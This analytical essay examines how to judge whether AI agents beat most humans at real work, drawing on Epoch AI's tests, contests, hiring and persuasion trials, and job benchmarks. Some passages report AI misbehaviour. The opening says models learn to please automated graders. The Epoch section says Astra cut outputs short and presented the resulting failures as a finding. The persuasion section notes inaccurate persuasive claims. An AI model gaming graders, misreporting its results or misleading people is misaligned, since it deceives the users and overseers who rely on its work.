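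Developers can also end up training models to please automated judges. The blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, automated scores will exaggerate the model's usefulness even when the judge can open every file.

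### Rejected at 65%

Epoch AI has tried judging AI work by whether it would accept it from its own staff, a standard that is harder to meet with output that only looks good. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one of its researchers gave AI agents some of his regular tasks and the agents failed all of them.

For the larger version in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help. This setup addresses one of Brand and Burnham's complaints, that the earlier benchmarks cut tasks off from the organization around them.

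*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% on the rubric. Epoch would be content to automate the task at 100%, but at 65% it would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The percentage counts how many requirements were met, and most of those may be easy ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, however well Astra had done the rest. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples,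 it put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

A rubric can give serious mistakes more weight. On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, a single material error, such as an invented citation, reduces an assignment's main score to zero, according to IBTimes UK. A similar rule would have brought Epoch's scores closer to its verdicts.

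Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and removed it from the test. Removing it is sensible for tracking what models still can't do, but it leaves a success out of the results. If the chart task had stayed in, the result would have been one acceptable task out of 12 instead of none out of 11.

Epoch's result is also compatible with the Remote Labor Index. A model that could do 15.8% of such tasks acceptably would fail all of 11 randomly chosen tasks about 15% of the time. Eleven tasks from one research organization are too few to rule out a success rate of up to 24%.

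The standard is what Epoch expects of its employees, which is well above what most people could do. Hong and colleagues give no scores for people, and a capable researcher from outside Epoch, knowing only what a new employee knows, might also score below 100% on a first attempt. So the 65% shows that the models couldn't replace Epoch's staff, but not whether they would outscore most people, or even most researchers.

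Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight points above Fable 5.1, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in its title, which top the index. The models could have improved a great deal and still not met the standard, since one serious error is enough to fail a report.

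## Contests and trials in real settings

Unlike Epoch AI's test of its own tasks, contests produce plenty of human scores. They attract people who want to win, use new problems, and give everyone the same rules and deadline. A researcher would have to pay a lot for a human baseline that met all these conditions.

Contest entrants choose to take part, so they don't represent people who do the work for a living. Some are much better than a typical practitioner, and others barely try. Contest problems also have to be short and easy to score, which excludes a lot of ordinary work.

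### Ninth place, ten minutes a problem

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDS, a ten-day data-science contest held in October 2025. Its 17 challenges came from six industries and included predicting which patients will return to hospital and which insurance claims are fraudulent. The organizers generated the data and hid some of the useful information in images, text and PDFs, so a standard method applied to the main table would do badly. Teams could use any AI tools. The organizers received more than 400 registrations, but only 29 teams, with 80 members in total, submitted working solutions.

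An entrant who ranks $r$-th among the $n$ who submit to a challenge gets a quantile score of

$$q = \frac{n+1-r}{n},$$

so the winner gets 1 and the last entrant gets $1/n$. A team that skips a challenge gets 0. The overall score averages these results within each industry and then across industries.

After the contest, the researchers ran three agents on the same challenges, all using Claude Opus 4.7, and calculated where each would have placed:

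| | Overall score | Place | Teams beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st | |
| MorphMind | 0.510 | 9th | 21 of 29 |
| Claude Code | 0.458 | 10th | 20 of 29 |
| Julius AI | 0.382 | 11th | 19 of 29 |
| Median team | 0.156 | | |

Each agent therefore beat about two-thirds of the teams or slightly more, but the best teams were far ahead of all three.

The median score was only 0.156. If every team had entered every challenge, the average would have been just over 0.5, so many teams must have skipped a lot of challenges. For example, the AI systems' scores on a bank-fraud challenge are all multiples of 1/19, which suggests that about 19 teams entered it and ten got zero. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that wrote one program per challenge and never revised it, would have come 14th with a score of 0.183.

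Part of the agents' lead over the median team comes from attempting every challenge, since teams scored zero on any they skipped. The middle entry among 19 scores 0.53, so MorphMind's average of 0.510 and Claude Code's of 0.458 mean that on a typical challenge they finished near the middle of the teams that submitted, or slightly below it. Whether they were "better than most" depends on why teams skipped challenges. A zero reflects a team's ability if the team skipped the challenge because it couldn't solve it, but is little evidence of ability if its members were busy that week.

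The conditions favored each side in different ways. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days for all 17 and could submit up to 100 times on each. But Opus 4.7 came out after the contest, so the agents used a newer model than any team could have.

The agents mostly relied on standard methods and made poor use of the images. Successful teams added knowledge that wasn't in the data, for example by comparing patients' vital signs with normal ranges. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The best teams did beat the agents, but no group had to work without AI, so the contest doesn't show whether people with AI outperform people alone. Giving the agents a few hours per challenge would show how much of the gap comes from the ten-minute limit.

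### Students, hobbyists and bots

AI systems have done better in programming contests. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12. Google's solved 10, which Google calculated would have placed it second among the teams.

The official ranking includes only the students. OpenAI said that the contest's judges scored its submissions the same way they scored the teams', and Google said that it followed the rules under the organizers' guidance. This is weaker confirmation than an official ranking, but much stronger than a company's own scoring. The finalists are among the best student programmers in the world, so these systems had very probably surpassed most programmers at contest problems. These problems take about 25 minutes each and come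 with a precise statement and a set of tests, unlike most programming work.

AI systems can enter the same forecasting contests as people. Metaculus (2026), which runs such contests, points out that questions about the future resist contamination because nobody knows the answers yet. The questions in its seasonal Metaculus Cup cover events in the following months, such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Cup for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

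According to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*, bots compete in the Cup alongside people but can't win prizes, so the placings come from the organizer's own scoring. Among hundreds of entrants, the top two bots beat every human, and the bot in fifth place beat all but two.

The share of entrants beaten can be very misleading for a bot that doesn't win, because entrants who skip questions make a mediocre result look excellent, as in AgentDS. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot that Metaculus had built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd against 1,130 people, which is in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot placed 33rd among them too, behind most of the people who made a serious effort.

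The scoring also favors bots. Entrants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, and a program can watch the news and update its forecasts all day. The human entrants had little financial reason to keep up, since they shared a prize of $5,000. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such rankings to results from exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head competitions.

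Tests against people with proven records are stricter. In Metaculus's contest between bots and paid professional forecasters in early 2026, the professionals still won. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. An AI system that ties with superforecasters has almost certainly surpassed most people who make forecasts, at least on questions of this kind. But decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier.

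### Job interviews by a machine

A field trial uses cases that come up at work instead of problems that contest organizers choose. Researchers assign each case at random to an agent or a person, so neither gets the easier ones, and then track the outcomes.

One of the largest such trials tested an AI interviewer at a recruitment firm hiring for customer-service jobs in the Philippines (*Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible, according to a summary in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned each eligible applicant to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. The main comparison excludes applicants who were offered a choice, which leaves 53,660 applications. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

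In the 2025 version of the paper, the AI interviewer increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. Since starts and retention rose by almost the same percentage, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as other hires. The firm gained by hiring more people from the same applications, with no obvious loss in quality.

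That is strong evidence that the AI did better than the firm's interviewers on average. It doesn't show that the AI could do the recruiters' whole job, because people still judged every applicant.

It also doesn't show that the AI was better than most of the interviewers, because a few weak ones can pull down the average. Suppose eight of a firm's ten interviewers produce 10 successful hires per 100 applicants and the other two produce only 2. If all ten see equally many applicants, the average is 8.4. An AI that produces 9.4 beats that average by 12% but is worse than eight of the ten interviewers. If the two weak interviewers instead handle half of the applicants, the average falls to 6, and an even worse AI could beat that average.

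An employer who can't tell good interviewers from bad ones might reasonably switch to the AI anyway, because the firm currently gets the pooled average, but one who can would do better to replace only the two weak ones. The firm needs a result for each interviewer to know which situation it is in. It presumably recorded who conducted each interview, so researchers might be able to get these results without a new experiment.

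### None of 318 persuaders

Researchers have measured individual people's persuasiveness in this way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and others, with 18,978 conversations. The people to be persuaded were paid online participants, so the setting was less natural than a job interview, but some persuaders were professionals and one experiment involved real money.

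In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive conversations lasted about 14 minutes. The participants, who weren't told whether their partner was human, then rated the proposal again.

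| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over control group | AI's further lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The researchers estimated the last lead with a slightly different model, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.)

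The debaters were almost certainly trying. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive won prizes of up to £1,000, and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

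The AI also beat the persuaders individually, as far as the data can show. Hackenburg and colleagues produced 318 estimates of persuasive effect for 275 people, including two for each coached debater. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

These estimates could hide an exceptional persuader. Each person had only about eight to 25 conversations on average, depending on the group, so the statistical model moves individual results towards the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 results were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as good as the AI, so there is no sign of a hidden group of people who outperform it.

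The group averages are informative here because the persuaders within each group seem to have been similarly good. Their true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The smallest lead in the table is nearly six times that, so an AI that beats a group's average by that much beats practically everyone in the group. Interviewers, accountants or programmers may differ from one another far more.

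The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted result is the relevant one for a campaign that wants to change minds by text message, because it can use the AI at full speed, but the restricted result is better evidence about who argues more skilfully. The platform also blocked pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written text but slowed them down.

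In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues call the AI more than three times as effective, but that ratio is quite uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations, but presumably most were spoken, and the study tested only text.

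Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still ahead, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.6. In the charity experiment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference after four and a half months.

Persuasion scores also don't measure whether the persuader told the truth. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A charity that replaced its canvassers with AI because of these results could raise more money but also mislead more donors.

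### Forty tax preparers

A trial could combine the strengths of these two experiments. Suppose a tax firm with 40 preparers wants to know whether an agent is better than most of them. Before anyone looked at the incoming returns, software would sort them by difficulty and randomly assign each one to the agent or to one of the preparers. The preparers would use their usual tools. Reviewers would check the returns without knowing who had prepared them.

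Each preparer would need to do many returns. If a preparer gets 60% of them right and the agent gets 70% right, the number of returns needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 190,$$

assuming that the agent has done enough returns for its own rate to be known precisely. That makes about 7,600 returns for the 40 preparers. It would be an enormous amount of work for a benchmark, but a tax firm has to prepare its clients' returns anyway.

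If the 40 preparers were a random sample from a larger group, the agent would have to beat at least 26 of them to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it is better than most of that group. If each person prepared fewer returns, luck would decide many of the individual comparisons.

Researchers could get by with fewer returns by estimating how much preparers differ, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuaders. If preparers' true success rates follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, an agent with success rate $a$ beats a share

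$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

of them. But on a normal curve, half of the people are below the average, so anything that beats the average automatically beats most people. For the firm with two weak interviewers, the mean is 8.4, the standard deviation is 3.2 and the AI's rate is 9.4. The formula puts the AI ahead of 62% of the interviewers, when it is really ahead of 20%. The trial should therefore publish an estimate for each worker, along with its margin of error, so that readers can see whether a few bad performers drag down the average.

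The firm would also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Leaving out difficult returns that the agent gives up on and passes to a person would make its results look better than they are. When a reviewer corrects a return before the client sees it, the firm should still count the original mistake and record the time taken to fix it.

Some mistakes are discovered only when the tax authority writes to the client, so the researchers would have to follow the returns for a year or two. They would also have to measure how serious the mistakes are. If a preparer makes 40 mistakes in 100 returns and each costs $50 to fix, the total is $2,000. An agent might make only 30, of which 29 cost $50 each and one costs $5,000 because the agent filed a return under the wrong person's name. The agent has the better success rate, but its mistakes cost the firm $6,450.

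Researchers would learn more about tax preparers in general by repeating the trial at several firms, including some that pay badly and some that serve complicated businesses, than by doubling the number of returns at the first firm.

### What freelance clients buy

Freelance platforms record what clients choose to buy with their own money, which benchmarks cannot do. These decisions can show whether AI is useful enough to change what clients buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

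Freelance hiring data can't show whether AI does the work better than most freelancers. A client might stop hiring a logo designer because a free AI logo is good enough, even if the designer's would have been better. Clients may also be hiring freelancers who use AI, in which case the sales are evidence about the person and the AI together. Demand for a service can also fall because of a weak economy or a change in fashion.

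Lower prices also don't show that AI outperforms people. Upwork (2026) reports that in generative AI and creative production, the number of new contracts rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that clients spent about 65% more on this work. Earnings per contract could have fallen for other reasons, such as AI making each job quicker, more beginners offering the service, or clients ordering smaller jobs.

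People can lose work to AI that has not surpassed them. A study described in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* found that after tools like ChatGPT arrived, high-earning freelancers lost more work and pay than lower-earning ones. If losing work meant being surpassed, AI would have overtaken the best freelancers before the mediocre ones, which is implausible. A likelier explanation is that expensive freelancers had the most to lose once clients had a cheap alternative that was nearly as good.

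Both companies behind the November study also have a commercial interest in its results, since OpenAI sells models and Upwork sells freelancers' services. Upwork could provide much better evidence by using its own records to compare similar jobs at similar prices. It could check how often clients accepted, disputed or reordered work done by agents alone and by individual freelancers. This comparison would be weaker than a randomized trial because clients would still choose whom to hire, but it would at least be about the quality of the work.

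The platform's records may also show what agents can't do. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, says in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) that clients' agents have been posting job advertisements for people to do tasks the agents can't complete. She says the agents haven't had much success hiring anyone so far.

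## From single tasks to a whole field of work

An agent that has to hire people for some tasks may still do the rest better than most freelancers. Whether it is better overall depends on how much of the work it can't do and how much that work matters.

To show that an AI agent is better than most people in a whole field, and not only at the tasks tested, researchers need a list of the field's tasks, a rule for sampling from it, a weight for each kind of task, and a rule for combining the results. Two teams could measure every task perfectly and still reach opposite conclusions if they made these choices differently.

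### Weighing the parts of a tax practice

Without a list of a field's tasks, researchers tend to test whatever is convenient. In *Agents’ Last Exam* (Snorkel AI, 2026), a talk transcript, two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, estimate that existing agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which makes up about 7% of the US job market. A better starting point is O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, activities and software of about a thousand occupations.

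The safest way to sample tasks is to draw them at random from records of actual work, but benchmark developers more often ask experts to contribute them. Experts will probably choose projects with complete files and clear results, and leave out messier work, such as a phone call in which a client slowly remembers a second job.

The weights could reflect the time people spend on each kind of task, its economic value, or the harm that errors do. Suppose that tax preparers do three kinds of work:

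| | Agent succeeds | Median preparer succeeds | Share of time | Share of fees | Share of possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 95% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Business returns | 70% | 75% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Disputes with the tax authority | 40% | 70% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The agent leads 82% to 80.5% when tasks are weighted by time, but trails 68.5% to 76.5% when they are weighted by fees and 54.5% to 73% when they are weighted by possible losses.

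An office manager who wants to know how many hours of work the agent could take over should weight tasks by the time preparers spend on them. The firm's owner may care more about fees, and its clients about losses. Time weights probably go out of date fastest. Once an agent does the simple returns in minutes, preparers will spend most of their hours on business returns and disputes, which this agent handles worse than they do.

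Some benchmarks already weight the parts of a task. Koc and colleagues mention TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where agents earn weighted points for reaching checkpoints, and MKA, which has 14,284 expert-weighted criteria for 200 professional tasks. Such weights can make a wrong total count for more than a missing heading, but they don't show how much the whole task matters in the job. OpenAI came closer to weighting by economic value when it chose occupations for GDPval by their total wages.

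Researchers should fix the weights before they see any results, so they can't pick the set that favors the side they prefer. They could also report results under several sets of weights. If the agent leads under all of them, readers don't need to agree on which set is right.

### Eight strong steps and two weak ones

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, the rule for combining scores can reverse the result. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten steps, all of which must go right, and success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The agent succeeds 99% of the time on eight of the steps and 40% of the time on the other two. The median worker succeeds 85% of the time on all ten.

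| Rule | Agent | Median worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the steps | 87% | 85% | The agent is ahead |
| At or above the human median on every step | 8 steps of 10 | 10 of 10 | The agent fails |
| Whole cases completed | 15% | 20% | The worker is ahead |

The last row comes from multiplying the success rates:

$$0.99^8 \times 0.40^2 \approx 0.15, \qquad 0.85^{10} \approx 0.20.$$

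An average lets strong steps make up for weak ones. This is reasonable when the steps are separate jobs, so that failing one leaves the others usable. Here the agent's lead also depends on weighting the steps equally, which gives the two weak steps 20% of the total. If those two should count for more than about 24%, the worker is ahead on the average too.

Requiring the agent to reach the median on every step avoids the need for weights, because no strength can offset a weakness. This requirement suits a claim that the agent is better at everything in the job. But it gets harder to meet as the number of steps grows, partly because of measurement error. If an agent truly reaches the median on all ten steps, and the test has a 95% chance of detecting this on each one, the agent would pass the whole test only about 60% of the time.

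Counting whole cases makes most sense when a client needs the finished result. The agent's completion rate then depends most on its weakest steps. Perfecting its eight strong steps would raise that rate only to 16%, while improving the two weak steps from 40% to just over 46% would raise it to the worker's rate.

The multiplication is valid only if failures on different steps are independent. If the agent's failures on the two weak steps always occurred in the same cases, it would complete about 37% of cases, well above the worker's rate. Researchers can't reliably calculate the completion rate from tests of separate steps, so they need to run whole cases.

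The example also shows why a firm might use both the agent and the worker. If the agent did its eight strong steps and the worker did the other two, they would complete about 67% of cases, far more than either could alone.

### Ten medians and nobody in the middle

Google DeepMind has proposed a version of the second rule for general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

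For each faculty, researchers would give the system a range of tasks that developers haven't seen and that an independent group has checked. A large, representative sample of educated adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample and is likely to do well in many real situations.

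That second reading is right for each faculty separately, but the people the system beats on memory may not be the ones it beats on reasoning. Suppose people's scores on the ten faculties follow normal curves. If the scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

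More than 90% of people would fail a test that required them to be above the median on every faculty. A system that fails it could still be better than most people on average, or better than most at nearly everything. Only about one person in 11 would be worse on every faculty than a system that barely passes.

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a profile. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar to one another. They may not isolate the faculty they are meant to test, or the system may have seen them before. A system's results can also vary widely when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one.

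The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, so the framework is a plan for measuring AI systems rather than evidence about them. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics to build new ones.

Even a profile based on real data would not show that a system is better than most accountants, because few people in the sample would be accountants. Burnell and colleagues also write that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work, and that anyone deploying a system should test it on the actual job.

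### An exam that no people took

Another benchmark is based on jobs instead of faculties. Yiyou Sun, one of its main developers at Berkeley, is quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* as saying the team built it to check predictions that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, collected with the help of more than 250 experts. The tasks come from projects the experts had already completed, often over days or weeks, such as simulating how plastic fills a mold. In June, the best set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully completed 24% of the 152 public tasks.

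That figure of about one task in four is out of date. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the center behind the benchmark, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.6%. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists a score of 45.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a revised set of 122 tasks (*Agents' Last Exam v1.1*). Sol scored 30.3% on the revised set, almost the same as before. The revised set is therefore probably not much easier, and most of the rise probably comes from better models.

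Sun and colleagues report no human scores. As on the Remote Labor Index, the original expert succeeds by definition, but another professional might not. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score. It exported a file of notes but left out the required PDF and screenshot, a kind of mistake people also make, so its work received a zero before the grader compared any notes.

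The exam therefore can't verify the prediction Sun wanted to test. A score of 24% is good evidence that agents in June could not take over this work unsupervised, but it doesn't show whether they were better or worse than most people in these fields.

"Almost all jobs" is also much broader than the exam. Sun and colleagues chose its fields by having a language model screen O\*NET for expert work that people do at a computer and that produces objectively checkable results. This left 117 of the 867 occupations in the official US classification, or about 13%, though the share of workers could be quite different. Many of the other jobs are physical, and robots are still poor at those. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford HAI's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

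The sampling rule made the 24% lower than it would otherwise have been. The public set includes all 38 tasks in the hardest tier, and GPT-5.5 completed none of them in Codex. Without those 38 tasks, it would have completed about 32% of the public set. The private set has a higher proportion of easier tasks.

The overall score gives every task the same weight, whatever its economic value. The revised set has 26 tasks in the physical and life sciences but only two in law, so science counts 13 times as much as law. Two tasks are also far too few to support any claim about lawyers.

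How results are combined matters here too. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% with partial credit but fully completed fewer than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed one more task than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% to 42.6%), but Astra had the higher average score (73.1% to 71.6%).

### Copying a game instead of designing one

A single score also hides large differences between fields. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged roughly 55 to 85% with partial credit in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the models had more practice with work close to programming. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A system may be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find similar or easier.

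Someone who does well at one part of a job tends to do well at related parts, which is why an exam can test only a small part of a profession. Bar examiners don't need to check whether a candidate can remember a client from one week to the next, because nearly everyone who passes can. An agent might pass the same exam without that ability, so its score is weaker evidence about the rest of the job.

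The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study by Nori and colleagues in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and were unusually difficult. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

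The result may show that the system is much better than unaided generalists at extraordinary cases, but it is poor evidence that the system is better at a generalist's job. Much of that job is handling ordinary complaints, and a generalist also has to take the patient's history and decide when to refer the patient to someone else.

Some parts of a job are hard to turn into test items because nobody can write an answer key for them. Sun and colleagues reject the role-playing game task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objectively checkable target. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, because software can compare the maps and characters. This tests whether an agent can use the program, but not whether it can invent a game people would want to play.

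When researchers write a clear brief, they remove other parts of ordinary work, such as finding out what the client wants, noticing that the request is a mistake, or remembering what went wrong last year. Margondai and colleagues add that human experts usually know the limits of their competence better than models do, although much of their evidence comes from older models.

How far the missing parts bias a claim about a field depends on their weight and on the size of the agent's lead elsewhere. Suppose that a test leaves out a share $u$ of the job, and that the agent leads by $d$ percentage points on the rest. On a weighted average, it stays ahead overall unless it trails on the missing part by more than

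$$\frac{1-u}{u}\,d.$$

An agent that leads people by 10 points on the tested 70% of a job would be behind overall if it trailed them by more than 23 points on the untested 30%. Gaps that large are realistic. In *AppSci-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 trailed people by 24 points at uncovering a simulated client's requirements.

A large lead is much safer. Opus 5 led Mercor's accountants by about 63 points. If it led by that much on 70% of an accountant's job, it would be ahead on the weighted average even if it failed at all the other work and the accountants never failed at any of it. But if every case included one of the missing steps and the agent always failed at that step, it would complete no cases.

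Leaving tasks out of a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. Mazeika and colleagues left back-end programming out of the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI dropped basic charts from its test once a model could make them. Benchmark designers who want a difficult test have good reason to drop tasks that agents can already do, so scores on difficult benchmarks probably understate how well agents do the checkable part of a job. But agents that score high on tidy, checkable tasks are probably worse at the whole job than their scores suggest, because the missing parts are often those for which AI developers have the least training data and the fewest automatic checks.

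To calculate either bias, researchers need to know what the benchmark leaves out. They could have a few dozen workers in a field keep a work diary for several ordinary weeks, then have other workers mark which entries the benchmark covers. That would give an estimate of $u$, and the uncovered entries would show which tasks to add next.

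## Whether beating most humans is the right test

If researchers tested an agent and a good sample of people on every part of a job, under equal conditions, they could say whether the agent is better than most humans at the work. Critics of such comparisons argue, for several reasons, that hardly anyone needs to know this.

### A bar on the floor

Most people can't do most specialized tasks, so beating most people at them proves very little, as the beginner in Finnish showed. Suppose a share $s$ of adults has learned a skill, and an agent outscores everyone who hasn't, plus a share $p$ of those who have. It then outscores a share

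$$1-s+sp$$

of all adults, which is more than half when

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{2s}.$$

If 80% of adults have the skill for a task, an agent can surpass most adults by beating everyone without the skill and 37.5% of those with it. If half or fewer have the skill, as is true of most professions, the agent doesn't need to beat any skilled person.

In a post on his website, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus writes that being "human-competitive" is now a minimum standard for AI on most digital tasks, rather than the frontier. He is more interested in which tasks people still do as well as the best AI. The first claim is probably right if "human" means any adult, but it goes too far if "human" means a professional, since the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed more than five in six freelance projects.

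The usual answer is to compare agents only with people who have the skill, as "Levels of AGI" does, but sometimes the comparison with people who lack it matters more. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to read her lease herself. An agent that reads leases better than she does could help her a great deal, even if every lawyer reads them better than the agent.

### The accountant has a chatbot too

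A firm that could replace its accountants with an agent can usually have the accountants use the agent instead. Suppose the accountants get 70% of tax returns right on their own, the agent gets 80% right on its own, and the accountants get 90% right when they use the agent. The agent has surpassed the accountants, but the firm would get twice as many returns wrong with the agent alone as with accountants who use it.

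In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine published experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

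Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The same researchers found a similar loss of 0.23 in a 2024 review of mostly older kinds of AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, the result in that review depended on who was stronger. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

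If an agent has surpassed a firm's staff, having the staff work on cases with it may make the results worse, because people sometimes overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were shown wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

How much a person and an AI can gain by working together also depends on whether they make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyzes this condition mathematically. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no decisions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of cases, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would get 96% right. If they fail on the same cases, no way of choosing can get more than 80% right.

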